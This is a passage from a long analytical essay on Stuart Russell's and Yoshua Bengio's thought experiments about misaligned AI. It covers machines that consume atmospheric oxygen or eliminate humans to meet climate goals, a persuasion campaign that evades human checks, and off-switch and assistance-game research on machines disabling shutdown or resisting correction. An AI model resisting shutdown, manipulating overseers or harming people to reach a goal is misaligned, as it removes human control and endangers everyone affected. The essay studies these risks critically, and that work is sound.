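Russell's choice of a catalyst makes things harder still. A catalyst speeds up a reaction that can already happen without an outside source of energy. It cannot reverse the reaction's direction or supply missing ingredients. Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling (2015), in *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres*, calculated what would happen if the air and oceans reacted all the way to equilibrium. Most of the oxygen would combine with nitrogen and water:

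2 N₂ + 5 O₂ + 2 H₂O ⇌ 4 H⁺ + 4 NO₃⁻

This reaction produces nitric acid. If it used a quarter of the oxygen, it would release about 7,400 Pmol of hydrogen ions into roughly 1.35 × 10²¹ litres of seawater, or 5.5 millimoles per litre. Substances already in the water would neutralise about 2.3 millimoles per litre, and the remaining 3.2 would lower the pH from about 8 today to about 2.5, similar to vinegar. A machine trying to cure acidification would therefore reject this method even if it placed no value on human survival.

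Some reactions do use oxygen and make water less acidic. For example, magnesium metal reacts with oxygen and water to form magnesium hydroxide, an alkali. Each molecule of oxygen yields four hydroxide ions, and neutralising a molecule of carbon dioxide takes at most two. Neutralising all 417 Pmol of carbon dioxide would therefore use about 210 Pmol of oxygen, or 0.6 per cent of the atmosphere's supply. The machine would also have to make the metal first, because magnesium occurs naturally only in compounds. A less efficient reaction could use more oxygen, but Russell's machine is supposed to choose an efficient one.

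*The Rates of Chemical Reactions*, a University of Oxford chemistry text, has a version of the story that works better. It discusses the search for a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from car exhaust, and warns that a catalyst which also sped up nitrogen's reaction with oxygen and water could strip the oxygen from the air and fill the oceans with dilute nitric acid. Nobody has found such a catalyst. But if the request in Russell's story were to clean up smog, the deadly reaction would at least run in the right direction, and the acid oceans would be another side effect.

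### Whether the error matters

Nobody seems to have published a correction of Russell's figure, perhaps because most readers take the story as an illustration. The mistake matters little for that purpose, since anyone telling the story can change the number. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would still be a disaster, and permanent on any human timescale. Keeling and colleagues explain that significant changes in atmospheric oxygen normally take millions of years, and that living things and soils hold too little carbon to make much difference.

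The story works less well as a premise, because a premise needs a method that could work. Russell's argument in the World Economic Forum interview can stand without the catalyst, because he also describes a reaction that poisons the fish, which is much easier to believe. The fish example shows that objectives leave things out, but killing the fish would fall far short of ending humanity.

The story fails as a forecast. A superintelligent machine could probably discover new and far better catalysts, but the oxygen would still need something to combine with. The machine could provide it by digging up rock or manufacturing metal on a planetary scale, but people would have far more chance to notice and stop that than a fast reaction in the sea.

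The mistake also shows why adding oxygen to an objective is harder than it looks. A fixed penalty for each percentage point lost, as in the earlier example of the rock and the catalyst, gives the first point the same weight as the sixtieth, but the harm does not grow evenly. The atmosphere has lost about 0.1 per cent of its oxygen since before the industrial revolution with no noticeable effect on health, while a loss of somewhere over half would kill almost everyone. Russell's figure for the fatal loss is too low, which would make a machine overcautious and might deprive people of a fast cure for the oceans. A figure that was too high by the same amount could lead the machine to kill them.

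## The climate-control story, in which people are the cause to be removed

Russell told this story in a New York Times article, *How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us*, in October 2019, as *Human Compatible* came out. In the story, a superintelligent system has the job of restoring carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration, and it concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

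He told it again around the same time on BBC Radio 4's Today programme, in the interview that Wells quotes, adding a second step. If people forbid the machine to kill anyone, it might instead persuade them to have fewer children, and humanity would still die out, but more slowly. The BBC's *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert*, a short item on the interview, leaves out the story but keeps its conclusion that the danger lies in machines becoming "too competent" at objectives that people have not thought through.

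Russell tells the fullest version of this story in the Mindscape interview of April 2020. Carroll asked him how vivid he could be about the way an AI would hurt people. Russell was reluctant to pick a scenario because listeners could propose a rule against whatever he described, and then a different scenario would happen. His story makes the same point. The machine traces the carbon dioxide to human economic activity and gets rid of the humans. People restate the request with a ban on killing, and the machine runs a social media campaign lasting decades that convinces everyone that having children is immoral. If anyone is left to make a third wish, the machine's solution to that one eliminates them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell recalls that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two, but in this story there may be nobody left to make the third.

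*The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a later podcast, combines this story with the ocean story. Andersen asked Russell about machines that know they are unsure what people want. Russell imagined one asking whether anybody would mind if it turned the oceans into sulphuric acid while fixing climate change. Andersen added "or make you all not have babies and wipe out humanity", and Russell agreed. The acid ocean is now damage caused by the climate fix, rather than the problem to solve, as it was in *Human Compatible*.

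### Deaths as a means

The ocean machine's score would be the same even if everyone survived its reaction. In the climate-control story, survivors lower the machine's score because they go on burning fuel, so it would have a reason to kill anyone it had missed.

Moral philosophers often judge killing someone as a means more harshly than causing a death that is only foreseen. The distinction makes no difference to a machine whose objective gives life no weight, but it can affect people's chances of survival. Suppose the designers of both machines had included a very small weight on human life. The ocean machine might then hand out breathing apparatus before starting the reaction, since this takes little time and doesn't interfere with the chemistry. The climate machine has no such easy way to protect people. Every person it spares causes some emissions, so the weight on their lives has to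 exceed everything the machine could gain from their absence.

The cancer machine in *Human Compatible* also uses people as a means, but it needs access to them, whereas the climate machine would achieve its goal equally well if everyone moved to another planet.

The machine would do just as well if everyone stayed and stopped burning fuel, because its objective rewards an end to emissions, and killing people is one way to get it. Russell passes over this quickly on Mindscape. He says the carbon dioxide comes from "the economic activities of humans", and in the next sentence the machine decides to get rid of the humans rather than the activities. Breathing adds no net carbon dioxide, because the carbon people exhale comes from food, and the plants at the start of the food chain took it out of the air. Somebody living entirely on clean power is therefore no obstacle to this machine. The story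 needs a further assumption, that removing people is easier than changing how they get their energy.

What people leave out of the request differs as well. Nobody would think to mention oxygen when asking for cleaner seawater, which is what makes the ocean story unsettling. Human life is about the first thing anyone would think of. That makes the climate-control story quicker to grasp and also quicker to dismiss, since the obvious reply is to tell the machine not to kill anyone. Russell needs the step about children to answer that reply. (It does not answer a different doubt, raised by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, about whether so intelligent a machine would act against people's interests at all.)

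### Whether the plan would meet the objective

The request concerns the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and removing people only stops them from adding more. David Keith, a climate scientist at the University of Chicago, said in an interview for the university that if you eliminate emissions "you've just stopped at making it worse". *Pandora's Toolbox*, a book on climate interventions, similarly warns that even if the world reaches net-zero emissions soon after 2050, the excess carbon dioxide will last for centuries or even millennia, according to a review in Physics World.

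*Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer et al., 2009) compares models of what happens to the carbon dioxide people emit by burning fossil fuels. The oceans absorb most of it over two to twenty centuries, fastest at the start, but 20 to 35 per cent is still in the air at the end of that time. Reactions with carbonate minerals remove more over several thousand years, and the weathering of rocks takes far longer to remove the rest.

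These shares allow a rough estimate of how well the machine would do. People have so far burned fuel containing about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, and every 2.1 billion tonnes or so added to the air raises the carbon dioxide concentration by one part per million (ppm). If everyone vanished today, between 100 and 175 billion tonnes would stay in the air after the oceans had absorbed their share, leaving the concentration 47 to 82 ppm above the preindustrial 280. This estimate is on the low side, because it assumes that forests grow back over the empty farmland and take up all the carbon that clearing them released.

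So the machine kills everyone and then misses its target for thousands of years. The effect on its score depends on how its objective treats delay. If the machine only has to reach the preindustrial level eventually, rock weathering will achieve that, but it would also do so if people stayed alive and gave up fossil fuels. If the objective discounts later rewards, as reinforcement learning systems usually do, a result that far away adds almost nothing to the score. At a discount of one per cent a year, a reward 5,000 years from now keeps less than a billionth of a billionth of its value.

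This is awkward for the story because Russell's complaint is that the machine is too competent. A machine that relied only on this plan would be incompetent, since it would have confused stopping the flow of carbon dioxide into the air with removing what is already there, a mistake climate scientists regularly have to correct in people.

### The version with fewer children

The second plan complies with the ban on killing but does much worse by the machine's own measure. Bradshaw and Brook, in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems* (2014), modelled the world's population up to 2100 under various changes in births and deaths. They found that there would probably still be 5 to 10 billion people in 2100, even with one-child policies everywhere or catastrophes that killed huge numbers of people. The total responds slowly to almost anything because so many people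 are young or will be born to parents who are already alive.

Russell's campaign goes further than any policy they modelled, because in the end nobody has children. Even if it succeeded overnight and today's babies were the last, the population would fall slowly. About 60 million people die each year, so around 7 billion would still be alive after 20 years, all of them adults, and the last would die more than a century from now.

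They would keep burning fuel all that time. The 8.2 billion people now alive have about 43 years left on average, and each accounts for roughly 1.25 tonnes of fossil carbon a year. If that rate never changed, they would burn another 440 billion tonnes before the last of them died, nearly as much as humanity has burned so far.

| What happens | Fossil carbon burned in total | Carbon dioxide after the oceans take their share |
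|---|---|---|
| Preindustrial level (the target) | None | 280 ppm |
| Everyone vanishes today | 500 billion tonnes | 325–360 ppm |
| Births stop today, emissions per person stay the same | 940 billion tonnes | 370–435 ppm |

In the last row, humanity goes extinct and the air might end up with about as much carbon dioxide as it has today (about 430 ppm), although the lower figures are more likely because the oceans absorb a larger share of a smaller release. In reality, people would probably move to cleaner energy during those decades. That would help the machine, but it would also remove its reason to get rid of them.

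The campaign doesn't have to work on everyone, either. If one person in a hundred ignored it and their families held steady at about 80 million people, they would emit about one per cent of what humanity does today. A machine able to remove any useful amount of carbon could easily offset those emissions. Nothing in the request requires the population to fall to zero, though Wells describes the result as the same "zero-human goal".

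The step about children does show well how little the machine needs to act. Lanier's reply to the ocean story would be to control the dangerous catalyst, but here the equipment is social media, which billions of people already use. Russell makes this point on Mindscape a few minutes before he tells the story. His example is Adolf Hitler, whose effect on the world did not depend on his own limbs. "He basically did it with words", Russell says, and AI systems can reach people with words too.

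A slow campaign gives people decades to notice the harm. In the earlier discussion of the robot that people can correct at intervals, slow change made correction possible, on the assumption that people would still recognise harm when they checked. A campaign that persuades people removes this safeguard, because its audience includes those doing the checking. Some people already argue for smaller families for the sake of the climate, so the machine's messages might not look out of place. A ban on killing doesn't cover this harm, and people might approve it at every stage.

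### What would meet the objective

To get back to 280 ppm within a lifetime, the machine would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Climate scientists treat this as separate from cutting emissions. *Climate as a 4D Problem* (Keith, 2026) introduces a lecture series with two lectures on carbon removal, one of which covers particular methods and their costs, risks and limits. The series then covers reflecting some sunlight back into space, which reduces the warming from carbon dioxide that has already built up.

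Reflecting sunlight would suit a machine asked to restore the temperature, but it would not help Russell's machine, because it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air. On the radio, Russell gave the carbon dioxide target a further purpose, that "our climate gets back into balance", and the choice between the two targets is a good everyday example of the problem he describes. A machine that aimed only at temperature could simply put reflective particles in the upper air. The oceans would go on acidifying, because its objective did not include them. This example does not require the machine to kill anyone, and it uses a method that scientists are studying.

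Suppose Russell's machine can remove 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which is an invented figure. It has to remove about 500 billion tonnes, including carbon the oceans release as the amount in the air falls. People emit about 10 billion tonnes a year, so if they continue, the net removal is 20 billion tonnes a year and the job takes 25 years. Without people it takes about 17 years, so removing them would shorten the job by about eight years, though it would not be enough on its own.

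Whether killing people is worthwhile for the machine depends on the risk of failure. If the objective awards 100 points for success and subtracts one for each year of waiting, leaving people alone scores 75. Killing them first scores about 83 if it works, but if it fails, they switch the machine off and it scores nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if the machine estimates its chance of killing them at 90 per cent or more.

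The machine's third choice is to replace fossil fuels. If it could phase them out evenly over five years, people would emit only another 25 billion tonnes, and the whole job would take 17.5 years, for a score of 82.5. Killing everyone would then be the better plan only if the machine were 99 per cent sure of succeeding. A machine that could overpower 8 billion people could presumably also build power stations, so "easiest" is the least convincing word in the story. Russell does assume a machine far more powerful than people, though, and a sufficiently powerful one might reach even 99 per cent certainty without much difficulty.

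Two small changes would give the story a plan that works. One is to have people ask the machine to end human carbon dioxide emissions as soon as possible. Getting rid of people would do almost exactly that on the first day. This is also a natural request, since governments set their climate targets largely in terms of emissions.

The other change, suggested earlier for the oceans, is to ask the machine to restore the carbon dioxide level and then keep it there with as much certainty as possible. The machine could remove the carbon by some ordinary method and still gain from getting rid of people afterwards, because they could always go back to burning fuel. Cleaner energy shrinks that gain, but never to zero. This version is less dramatic than Russell's, but the trouble would come after decades of good results.

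Russell might think this arithmetic is irrelevant. He told Carroll that chimpanzees a few thousand years ago could not have predicted how the arrival of humans would end for them, and that once a species gives up control to a more capable one, the exact details hardly matter. That is a fair defence of the general warning, but this story's effect depends entirely on one detail, the machine's discovery that people are the simplest thing to remove. If a superior machine's methods are unpredictable, we can't predict that it will choose this one.

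### When the fossil fuel industry is the machine

Climate change has a quite different role when Russell compares AI with the fossil fuel industry, as he did in the Mindscape interview. He made the same comparison in a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, which the NZ Herald reprinted. There he added that the industry "has won" and "has outwitted the rest of the human race".

In this use of the example, a machine has already damaged the climate, rather than being asked to repair it. Russell connects the two uses within a few minutes on Mindscape. He says that fossil fuel companies change the physical environment as a side effect of what they do and that you could imagine wanting to fix that problem, then introduces the climate-control machine. Together, the two uses form a single story in which one badly aimed system causes the trouble and people build another to clean it up.

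The comparison with the industry is closer to the ocean story than to the climate-control story. Carbon dioxide in the air doesn't add to an oil company's profits. It is a side effect of the product, as the loss of oxygen is a side effect of the catalyst. The industry also needs people as customers, whereas the climate-control machine would get a better score if people disappeared. So the comparison doesn't support the idea that a system with a narrow objective would set out to remove people.

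"Outwitted" is also too strong. The industry has fought restrictions, but billions of people buy its fuel because it heats their homes and moves their goods, and many of them vote against raising its price. Much of the industry's success comes from giving customers what they want now in ways that harm people later or elsewhere. A machine that overpowered humanity would not need customers. Russell goes further in the column than on the podcast, calling the industry "a sort of a superintelligent entity", but its size and persistence are enough to explain most of what it has done.

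Still, the comparison has an advantage over both invented stories because people have tried to correct this machine, and others can study the results. Thornhill mentions the standard remedy, a carbon tax, which makes companies pay for damage that would otherwise be missing from their accounts. In the terms used earlier for the rock and the catalyst, the tax puts a positive weight on something that previously had zero weight in the objective. A company under such a tax still maximises profit, but it emits less because emissions now cost money.

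Economists have understood this remedy for decades, yet most of the world's emissions still carry no carbon price or one well below the usual estimates of the damage. Working out a reasonable weight was easier than getting it adopted. The companies whose objective the tax would change have had strong reasons to oppose it and the money to do so. Russell expects a machine with a fixed objective to resist correction for a similar reason, since changing its objective would make it less likely to achieve its current one.

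## Why longer lists of prohibitions fail, and what Russell proposes instead

A carbon tax corrects one omission, long after people noticed the damage. Russell thinks correcting objectives one omission at a time will never make a very capable machine safe, and he continues the ocean story in the World Economic Forum interview to explain why. People tell the machine not to forget the oxygen, and then a side effect of the reaction poisons all the fish. They tell it to spare the fish, and then they have to think of the seaweed, and the list goes "on and on and on", according to GoTranscript's transcript. The ban on killing in the climate-control story fails in much the same way.

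### What another prohibition achieves

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A machine with a fixed objective gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out.
2. People cannot think of everything they care about in advance.
3. When people prohibit one method, the machine takes the best of those that remain.
4. Some of the remaining methods destroy something that people did not list.
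5. A very capable machine may do this before people can correct the list.

If all five premises hold, adding prohibitions will not make the machine safe. Under the standard model, the machine necessarily ignores whatever was left out and moves on to its next-best method, and few people would claim they could list everything they value. The premise that the remaining methods include destructive ones is more doubtful, because it depends on the job.

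In the earlier example, people need 100 things, and if none are protected, the chance that all of them survive is about 37 per cent. Protecting 90 of them raises that chance to 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. A long list therefore helps a great deal, which is easy to forget when Russell tells the story. But a one in ten chance of losing something essential is still far too high, and the ten things left off the list are probably the hardest to think of.

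A prohibition can also fail because of its wording. Russell's last one covers anything that would cause "all the seaweed to die", so a machine that took it literally could kill all but one small patch.

*Book Review*, a post about *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls such patches "epicycles", after the extra circles astronomers added to a model of the planets that wrongly put the Earth at the center. The comparison fits if the fault lies in the fixed objective itself, as Russell believes.

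### A machine that knows its list is incomplete

People manage without long lists of prohibitions because they know that they don't know everything other people care about. Russell imagines sending someone for coffee at the George V hotel in Paris, where it costs 13 euros. That person would normally come back and ask whether you still want it. Similarly, someone repainting your house would ask before taking off the drainpipes. Russell proposes that engineers build machines that are uncertain about the objective, with only partial knowledge of what people want.

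*You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* lists Russell's three principles from *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. The machine then treats "fix the oceans" as evidence about its objective, along with everything else people say, choose or leave alone, rather than as the objective itself. *Book Review* points out that this also removes a reason to cheat. A powerful enough machine rewarded for hearing "thank you" could threaten people until they said it a million times, but it would gain nothing by doing so if the thanks were only evidence that it had done well.

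To see why such a machine asks questions, suppose it could repair the oceans faster by using up a substance that nobody put on the list. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that nobody minds, in which case using the substance is worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance that people need it badly, in which case using it is worth −1,000. Asking reduces the total value by 1, and people answer correctly.

Using the substance without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. Asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, because the machine gets the 10 when people say yes and nothing when they say no. The last column shows the same choice for a standard-model machine, which is certain that the substance has no value to anyone.

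| Option | Uncertain machine | Certain machine |
|---|---|---|
| Use the substance | −91 | 10 |
| Ask first | 8 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The certain machine goes ahead, because asking could only lose it a point. The uncertain machine would still ask even if its estimate of the chance of harm were much lower. Asking loses 1 point and avoids a possible loss of 1,000, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above one in a thousand.

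Unlike a list of prohibitions, this approach does not require people to have thought of the substance beforehand, or the machine to have information about what it is for. The machine treats anything people forgot as something that might matter a great deal until it learns otherwise.

Uncertainty achieves this only if the machine has somebody to ask. Russell notes in *If We Succeed* that a machine that will never resolve its uncertainty can replace it with an average, and then behave exactly as if it had a fixed objective. In the example, it would treat the substance as having a known value of −91 and do nothing, which is safe but leaves the oceans acidic.

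When the machine asks permission to use the catalyst, it also has to tell people that the reaction will consume oxygen. People know that they want to breathe, but in Russell's story only the machine could know what the reaction does. Someone who hears only "May I use this catalyst?" may say yes without knowing about the oxygen. If people give the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 8 − 109e, which is worse than doing nothing once e exceeds about 7 per cent.

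### Assistance games and the off switch

Russell, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now call their models assistance games. In the simplest one, a human and a robot act in the same world. Only the human knows the reward function, but the robot receives the same reward as the human. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function the human might have, and revises it as it watches the human. The best strategy for the pair may involve the human teaching the robot, because watching a person make coffee efficiently, for example, is not a very good way for it to learn what the person wants.

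*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a robot that can stop people from switching it off. The robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is then

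Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first quantity in the brackets is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting alone. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. For the unlisted substance, the two quantities are 9 and 100, so Δ is 9. Subtracting 1 for asking the question gives the 8 in the table.

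Russell's example in *Human Compatible*, which Neth (2025) works through in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, is a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the robot still asks but has very little reason to.

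That small margin matters because real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should obviously not offer its passenger an off switch. For a human who makes random errors, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how quickly π rises with the action's true value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot has more reason to wait if it is very unsure and the human's decisions track what is good for them, and less if it has a strong opinion and the human often overrules it. A robot that is certain defers only to a perfectly rational human.

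Designers cannot solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, because it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing, and that the loss grows with the number of possible actions. The loss could be large for ocean acidification, where a machine might have thousands of methods to choose from.

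*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows what the action would do, and lets the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. The machine can still always defer to a human who is rational and fully informed, but otherwise it may have new reasons to disable the switch. People judging an unfamiliar catalyst might be rational, but they would not be fully informed.

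### When the machine starts from a mistake

Carey (2017) asks in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* what happens if the programmers make an error. In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2, if people don't mind its effects, or −50, if they do. A safe action is always worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it value the risky action at 54 when the action is actually worth −50.

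The faulty machine understands what people tell it but takes the risky action anyway, because it rates that action as better either way. The action loses 50 points in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever people say. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, since the machine has no reason to obey it.

If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the command, people can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any machine that disobeys. But a faulty machine will avoid the shutdown button if it finds a way to. Carey concludes that designers need a small, simple shutdown module that they can check separately and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The machine would also need some reason to keep the module.

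An omission can do the same damage as a sign error, even if it is in the machine's prior instead of its objective. If the prior gives no chance to people valuing oxygen, the machine will behave exactly like the certain machine in the table. No amount of evidence will change that, because updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

I think this problem is serious but smaller than the original. With a list, somebody has to think of oxygen to protect it, but with a prior, the designers only have to let the machine suppose that people might value almost anything it could use up. Russell makes a similar defence in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that includes his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compares the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing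 a method that finds the answer is real progress over guessing it.

A very broad prior also causes problems. *Book Review* describes an example from Russell's book in which a robot learns that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when that person actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered this possibility cannot learn it, but one that considers every possibility learns only what paperclips are worth to this person at one minute on one day. A machine fixing ocean acidification with a prior that broad might have a thousand questions about a method worth 10 points, and lose a point for each one it asks.

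Neth adds that even a machine with reasonable beliefs may decide not to ask. In the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90, the robot does better to book without asking if Alice's answers are wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Alice might lie or deceive herself, or the robot might mishear her. Neth also discusses a plan from *Human Compatible* that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. A machine might carry out this plan without asking if it were confident that people would accept it and slightly doubted that asking would reveal their real preferences.

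Wrong answers had the opposite effect on the machine with the unlisted substance, which stopped asking and did nothing. Acting without asking was worth −91, so doing nothing was its next-best choice. Alice's robot, by contrast, already expected her to like the hotel. Unreliable answers are therefore most dangerous when the machine is already inclined to act, as it would be with a cheap and effective cure for the oceans that it considered very unlikely to cause harm.

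Neth's other reason is that some machines may prefer not to get the information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn something, in case the evidence misleads it. A machine can also prefer this if it isn't sure it will revise its beliefs correctly, and exact revision is too hard to compute in general.

### When the machine has learned enough

A machine that asks because it is uncertain may stop once it has its answers. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects to Russell's whole approach on these grounds. Suppose a machine thinks that one of three objectives is right. When it starts pursuing the first, people run for the off switch, so it infers that the first was wrong. It cannot tell which of the other two is right, and a compromise would serve both badly. Letting people switch it off looks attractive, because they will pursue the right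 objective themselves.

But the machine could instead prevent the shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue whatever objective it has settled on. It would judge this better than leaving the job to people, who are less capable. A machine that expects to learn that much may resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2016, noting that their robot learns only from the human's use of the switch. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

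The Astral Codex Ten post illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

Russell replied that this machine is completely certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its designers gave it an absurd prior. With a sensible prior, it would keep asking unless it already knew the answer. He added that the prior need not include the exact truth. If the closest objective in the prior would give people 99.9 per cent of the benefit, they would probably still be much better off than without the machine.

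Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to converge on something far from human values.

Russell's 99.9 per cent measures how good the outcome is, so he is assuming that a nearly correct objective leads to a nearly ideal world. The theorem on omitted variables gives a reason to doubt this, since an objective could be right about everything except oxygen and still lead to a world without any. According to the post, the dispute depends on whether the machine could end up with a mistaken model of human preferences that nothing would correct. Carey's sign error is a simple way for that to happen, so I think Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point.

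The objection has little force against the ocean story itself, though. A machine that studied people even briefly would learn that they need air. Once it was almost certain that they object to suffocating, it would leave the oxygen alone without needing to ask. It is more likely to make mistakes about things on which people disagree or contradict themselves, such as how much an orange sky matters. In those cases the machine might stop asking too soon, and people would want an off switch that works whatever the machine believes.

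### What researchers have built

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a project that included Russell, moved to Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The player sees the plan of a house, and an AI assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans.

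A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build next to nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the player's next move, and a separate search procedure, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to choose what to do.

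With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them, a small working example of a machine treating a correction as evidence about the objective.

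To try to fix the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues also rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this small change to the objective could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building houses.

AssistanceZero learns by watching and cannot ask questions in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can. It uses a language model to guess what the user might mean, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience of asking. This is the calculation from the unlisted-substance example, with the language model estimating the numbers. In a test on household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences when given examples of other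 users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

Ordinary language models are worse at asking for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked less when they put more effort into a problem, apparently because that effort went into writing a better answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when someone asks them to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification on their own. In 2022 Russell complained that AI systems lacked the ability to check with people first. Today's models have most of that ability but seldom use it, which better training might fix. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes one attempt to train models to adjust how often they ask according to how much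 of a burden asking would be.

None of these tests includes anything like the loss of the oxygen. In the household tasks, the score runs from zero to one, so a wrong guess can at worst earn nothing. The strongest mathematical guarantee has a similar limitation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026, again with Russell) gives the first efficient learning methods that provably do well when a human and an assistant play many rounds. Over time, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a standard assumption about the limits of computation is false. But the assistant learns by seeing the reward after each round, and its early mistakes matter less as the rounds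 go on, whereas there would be only one round with a catalyst that consumes the world's oxygen.

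## Bengio's virus story and other versions in which people are obstacles

The virus story takes up a single sentence of Bengio's May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. People ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that "decimates the human population". Bengio writes that the AI might do this because the instructions were not clear enough about what harm meant and because people are the main obstacle to fixing the crisis.

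### The claim the story supports

Bengio organizes the post into definitions, hypotheses and claims. He calls an AI "potentially rogue" if it is autonomous and could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. An autonomous, goal-directed system sets its own goals, which may be subgoals of one that people gave it. His Claim 2 is that a superintelligent system of this kind is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

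The argument assumes a system that is smarter than every human, even in emotional intelligence, which helps it influence people. Nothing in its goals guarantees that it will respect people's needs, so it could do them catastrophic harm, which is all "potentially rogue" means. Bengio adds that major harm may follow if people compete with the system for resources or power, or become a resource or an obstacle for it. He illustrates this with the virus story.

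Bengio admits that Claim 2 basically follows from his definitions. Under them, a system could ignore human welfare for its whole existence, hurt nobody, and still count as potentially rogue. The virus story therefore illustrates the claim but isn't needed to support it.

Bengio then considers the objection that the harm might not happen and that people may learn to build well-aligned systems. He accepts both points, but replies that nobody has yet worked out how to build such systems, and that the difference in power between an AI and humans may amplify a slight misalignment.

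He compares this to corporations, some of which pollute and pay the fine because it costs them less than they gain. Suppose the fine for dumping waste is £1 million. A small firm that would save £200,000 by dumping obeys the law, while a large one that would save £5 million dumps and pays. Both firms want profit and face the same law, and they act differently only because the large one has more to gain. Similarly, a machine that slightly undervalues human life might be harmless until it becomes powerful enough to gain a great deal from the error.

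This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell us how likely the disaster is. A month later, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
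- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The virus story is a case of C. A reader who answers 50, 20, 30 and 80 per cent gets a risk of 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2, or 4.4 per cent. If accidents like the one in the story were impossible, the same reader would get 2 per cent, so accidents account for slightly more than half the risk. The formula treats B and C as independent and the same defences as equally effective against both, which is doubtful.

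### Unclear instructions and people in the way

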